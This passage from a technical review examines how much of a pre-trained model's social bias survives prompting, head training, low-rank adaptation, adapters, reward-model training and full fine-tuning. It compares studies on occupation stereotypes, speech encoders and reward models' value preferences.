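The results most likely conflict because the successful edits were closer to the task. LEACE and FairSplit edited vectors from the same kind of image the classifier would see. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the benefit was largest between two halves of one dataset, smaller between two hate-speech datasets, and absent between biographies and coreference. Steed and colleagues edited general gender directions in RoBERTa, and the encoder's ranking of occupations by stereotype hardly changed. FACU falls in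 between because loan questions are related to credit and employment decisions but look nothing like a row of census data.

The later training also differed. Steed and colleagues updated all of RoBERTa's weights on a very large set of biographies, so the classifier could recover gender from proxies in the text. The heads trained after LEACE and FairSplit could not change the vectors. But this difference cannot fully explain the results, because FACU had small effects even with frozen models, and Jin and colleagues found some benefit after full fine-tuning.

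Part of the disagreement comes from studies using different measures of fairness. Erasure that equalises groups' average scores acts almost directly on the parity gap. Steed and colleagues measured the ratio of men's and women's true positive rates, which a method like LEACE can improve, leave unchanged or reverse, depending on how the labels differ between groups. FairSplit narrowed both kinds of gap on its second task, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement either.

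The ACS Employment results also suggest that the encoder and the task data may each be able to sustain the same bias. If so, debiasing the encoder will appear to fail while the task data remain skewed. Steed and colleagues rebalanced the biographies only with the original encoder, so their null result does not rule out a larger benefit from correcting the encoder and the data together.

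## How much task training displaces an encoder's bias?

If the task data determine a classifier's bias, the differences between encoders should shrink as developers train for longer and change more of the model. In order of increasing change, developers can prompt the model, which leaves its weights unchanged; train a head on a frozen encoder; apply a low-rank update, which adjusts the existing weights within narrow limits; or fine-tune the full model. On this view, an encoder's bias should persist most under prompting and least under full fine-tuning.

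A bias can also shrink without changing its pattern. If adaptation halved every gap, the correlation between the old and new gaps would still be 1.

### Prompting

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either occupation. The researchers first measured which occupation each model favoured when continuing plain text, then gave it the same choice as a multiple-choice question. Both times, they measured an occupation's bias as the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one. Using the same score at both stages avoids the mismatch between measures that weakened many earlier comparisons.

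Across 40 occupations, every model's biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher. On questions about other characteristics, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The size of the bias was less stable. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22.0 points to 9.9 when it answered questions, although the correlation was 0.94.

An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), also tested prompts that asked for fair or biased answers. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or above in all four models. For Llama 3 8B, the table combines results from both versions.

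| What the prompt contained | Average bias, in points | Correlation with the original bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text to continue | 36.9 | 1 (the reference) |
| A question | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| A question and a request to promote gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| A question and a request to embrace misogyny | 32.8 | 0.97 |
| A question and 100 examples that defy stereotypes, mostly about the most biased occupations | 15.1 | 0.91 |
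| A question and a statement that most people in the two occupations defy the stereotype | 9.3 | −0.47 |

The last prompt made a claim about the two occupations in the sentence, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. The model then favored the opposite of the usual stereotypes, so the correlation became negative. Replacing "most" with "all" also reversed the pattern in Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, but not in Falcon 40B, where the correlation was still 0.87. Information that directly contradicts a bias can therefore override it without changing the model's weights, while a general request for fairness has little effect.

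Sivakumar and colleagues train no head in these experiments, so the results cannot show what task training does to an inherited bias. A strong correlation is likely because the same network answers two similar questions about the same sentences, and they make no causal claim. The correlations also do not show that differences between models persist. If all four models associate carpenters with men and nurses with women, Llama's biases before prompting would probably correlate with Falcon's biases afterwards too. The published results may also contain an error, because the figures for Mistral and Llama 3 8B answering questions without examples are identical in all eight columns.

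Ordinary labelled examples can have a larger effect when their labels are related to the bias. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. These are the gaps between men and women for GPT-4o-mini.

| How the model learned the task | Parity gap | TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.258 | 0.158 | 78.5% |
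| Randomly chosen examples in the prompt | 0.152 | 0.042 | 79.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the full training set | 0.168 | 0.055 | 87.1% |

Here prompting with a few examples narrowed the gaps about as much as fine-tuning did, although fine-tuning was much more accurate. The first two rows come from random samples of 512 people, so small differences between rows mean little. Across six tasks, fine-tuning gave significantly smaller gaps than prompting with examples in 72.2% of comparisons. However, the study's average reductions of 42% to 54% come from fine-tuning on data that the team had altered to reduce bias. Those alterations alone cut the gaps by about 40% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, so much of the advantage came from better data rather than from updating the weights.

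### Speech encoders with a trained head

*Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026) trained linear heads on every layer of eight frozen speech encoders, one set to transcribe speech and another to identify the speaker. For each characteristic, such as age, it measured bias as the average absolute difference between each group's error rate and the overall rate.

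Some groups had higher error rates from the first layers onwards. Transcription was worst for children and non-native speakers, while speaker identification was worst for children and women. The layers best for identifying speakers had the least bias, but the layers best for transcription had close to the most. The same encoder, with fixed weights, can therefore disadvantage different groups depending on the task.

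Herron and colleagues go too far in arguing that any bias they observed must come from the encoder. They reason that a linear head is too simple to learn much bias of its own, but even a linear head can rely on group-related features when they help to predict the labels. An encoder trained only on French had the same pattern of errors for non-native English speakers as encoders trained on English. A shortage of non-native English speakers in the pre-training data cannot explain this. The team suggests that some groups' recordings may be inherently harder to model, in which case another encoder might leave a similar gap.

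Their study did not include an encoder trained on a different mix of speakers. An older study, *Don't speak too fast* (2021), varied the proportions of male and female voices in the pre-training data. For speaker identification, accuracy on women's voices dropped rapidly as the share of male voices rose, and the reverse happened for men. Emotion recognition was much less affected. Adding a small amount of speech from the missing gender to the pre-training data recovered much of the overall loss. These results are better evidence that pre-training can cause a gap, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

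### Updating only some of the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W* + *BA*,

where *W* stays frozen and training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is called the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-2 update trains only 16,384 numbers, or 0.1% as many. At rank 64, the figure is 3.1%. A low rank also limits the kind of change training can make, because the update can shift the layer's output along only *r* directions.

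Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) tested whether low-rank fine-tuning preserves bias in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*. They collected toxic or stereotyped sentences about gender and sexuality that Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B had generated, then trained the models on harmless replacements. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful output. Low-rank fine-tuning left much of it, though the results came closer to those of full fine-tuning as the rank increased. In a separate test, they trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of reviews, using data in which they had made one group scarce. The accuracy gap between that group and the majority was wider at lower ranks.

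*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two language models and two image models, using tasks such as detecting hate speech and estimating age from faces. It found no consistent fairness disadvantage for LoRA, and LoRA's rank had little effect on the gaps between groups. With ViT-Base, the smaller image model, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning at estimating the age of Black people, but this difference disappeared with the stronger Swin-v2-Large.

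The studies addressed different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Das, Romanelli and colleagues trained their language models to abandon a bias, so any limit on learning left more of it in place. Ding and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that did not teach fairness, so little in the training pushed either LoRA or full fine-tuning to remove the original bias. They also made sure that LoRA could match full fine-tuning's overall performance. In the GPT-2 experiment, the low-rank models may have learned the task less well, which would most hurt the group with the fewest examples.

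Updating fewer weights can even reduce bias. *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) studied models that summarise text by replacing each person's name in short Wikipedia biographies with one typical of another country. When the French sprinter Antoine Richard became "Naoki Tsukahara", the language model BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the text still described him as French. The table shows how often BART replaced the stated nationality with the one suggested by the name.

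| Training method | American names | European names | Asian names | African names | All names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 12.9% |
| Adapters (small added layers) | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

Adapters roughly halved the errors, but Asian names still had the most. Across countries, the fine-tuned model's error rate had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how accurately the original BART guessed a person's nationality from the name alone. Training BART on two cleaner sets of news summaries made the errors much rarer, but the same correlation was 0.91 and 0.94 for the resulting models. The task data therefore affected how often the model made these errors, but their pattern across countries still followed the pre-trained associations.

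Full fine-tuning probably did worse partly because many summaries in the original training set contain facts missing from the article. Fitting those summaries closely may teach BART to add unsupported facts, which it then takes from its associations between names and countries. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) also finds less bias with adapters than with full fine-tuning, but warns that diverse training data become critical when few weights can change. Neither study trained a classifier, but their results are evidence against the idea that updating more weights always weakens an encoder's bias.

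### What reward models keep from their base models

A reward model is a language model trained to score which of two answers people prefer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots, so its biases can affect what those chatbots learn to say. Training usually starts from an existing language model and minimises

−log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer)),

where *r* is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss depends only on differences between answers that appear together in the data, which leaves many other comparisons to whatever the base model has already learned.

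In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading public reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They gave each model 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then ranked the models' scores for words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled. Some of the words express agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and others express communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "friends").

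When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

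Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

Comparing the public models does not isolate the effect of the base model, because their developers used different data and methods. The models also differ in size, as three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the base models. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the words, both before and after instruction tuning (training to follow requests).

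They also compared the two families across all possible answers of one token, the unit of text that a language model processes. They scored each token by

½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*),

where *p* is its probability under Gemma and *q* its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps the score close to zero for tokens that neither model would use. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love". The difference generally grew with model size.

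The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both used identical data and settings, with a LoRA rank of 32. On about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 or so of 9,578 steps, and then levelled off without closing. The Gemma-based model had raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model had raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

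The team also trained both models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and the source of the data made little difference. But the gap did not close for a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. On the Skywork data, the difference between Qwen and Llama seemed, if anything, to widen. The team fixed the random seeds, so these runs show little about how much the threshold would vary by chance.

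A gap also remained between two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a penalty meant to preserve the base model's ability to write text. The penalty may also have preserved the base model's values, but Christian and colleagues say that establishing this would require more targeted experiments.

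The controlled runs are good evidence of inheritance, because changing the base model changed the scores while the task data stayed the same, but they are not evidence of amplification. There is no correct balance between agency and communion to use as a baseline, the team did not measure the balance in the preference data, and neither Llama nor Gemma is an unbiased control for the other. The narrowing gap shows only that training made the two models more alike, and both could have moved towards a bias in the preference data. The base models also differ in architecture, size and training text, so the experiment does not identify what in pre-training produced the difference.

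### Full fine-tuning

After studying the frozen speech encoders, Herron and colleagues fine-tuned them to transcribe English. They trained for 5,000 steps with the encoder frozen, then for 25,000 with it unfrozen. New linear heads trained on the fine-tuned encoders made fewer errors overall, particularly on the later layers, but the bias between groups barely changed. A method that trains the later layers to ignore who is speaking gave the same result.

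The team measured bias as a difference in error rates, so they could have missed an increase in relative disadvantage. For example, if the overall error rate fell from 30% to 15% and the rate for non-native speakers fell from 40% to 25%, the difference would stay at 10 points, but the non-native speakers' rate would go from 1.33 to 1.67 times the overall rate. The new heads could also have recreated some of the gap from their own training data, as happened when Orgad and colleagues replaced the head of a debiased classifier. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning did not remove the gap, but not that pre-training caused it.

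Results for image classifiers are more favourable. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses seven datasets to compare networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks trained from scratch. Pre-training improved overall performance without making the results less fair. This fits the view that the task data determine the bias, but it does not rule out bias inherited from pre-training.

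Wang and Russakovsky found inherited biases easier to correct than Salman and colleagues did, and suggest this is probably because Salman and colleagues froze layers. Freezing layers cannot be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues also found inherited bias after full fine-tuning.

Biases in language models often persist through instruction tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning and found that average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. Across occupations, the biases before and after tuning had correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Itzhak and colleagues found that their models' cognitive biases grouped more by pre-trained model than by instruction data. They trained these models using LoRA with high ranks, but they found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2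 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

That grouping was statistically significant but loose. The silhouette score, which measures how tightly items cluster on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 when Itzhak and colleagues grouped their models by pre-trained model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They had also cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, which gave it less opportunity to change the model. The average biases of their retrained models correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned models, so their method reproduced the original training imperfectly.

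### Amount of data, relevance of the data, or number of weights

The number of trainable weights does not, by itself, reliably predict how much of the encoder's bias training will displace. A prompt reversed a stereotype without changing any weights, while full fine-tuning left the speech gaps in place and made the summaries worse than adapters did. The number seems to matter most when the training data oppose the encoder's bias, as in the toxicity experiments, because training only a few weights may then be unable to correct it.

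The relevance of the task data to the bias explains more of the results. Every example in the census data links a person's sex to an income, which gives the model direct evidence about the association. Most preference pairs probably contain little evidence about whether freedom is better than love, and a loss averaged over all speakers does not specifically push a speech encoder to improve most for children. Steed and colleagues' toxicity classifiers also kept their pattern of bias when the task data contained no mentions of the groups concerned. However, none of these studies measured how relevant its data were, and it is easy to call data irrelevant after they have failed to change a bias.

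The relevance of the training data also affects how much of it a developer needs. The bias of Wang and Russakovsky's face classifiers no longer varied with the encoder after about 512 or 4,096 training images, depending on the attribute, far fewer than the roughly 100,000 preference pairs for reward models. Each face was labeled for the attribute under study, whereas a preference pair records only which of two answers someone preferred. These thresholds come from different models, measures and training methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

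The Qwen result does not fit any of the three explanations. The Qwen-based reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others and with the same LoRA rank, but the gap between it and them did not close. Ding and colleagues likewise found that the effect of LoRA on group gaps changed with the base model. Some encoders' biases may be harder to change through training, or may start further from the patterns in the task data, so a threshold measured on one pair of encoders may not apply to another.
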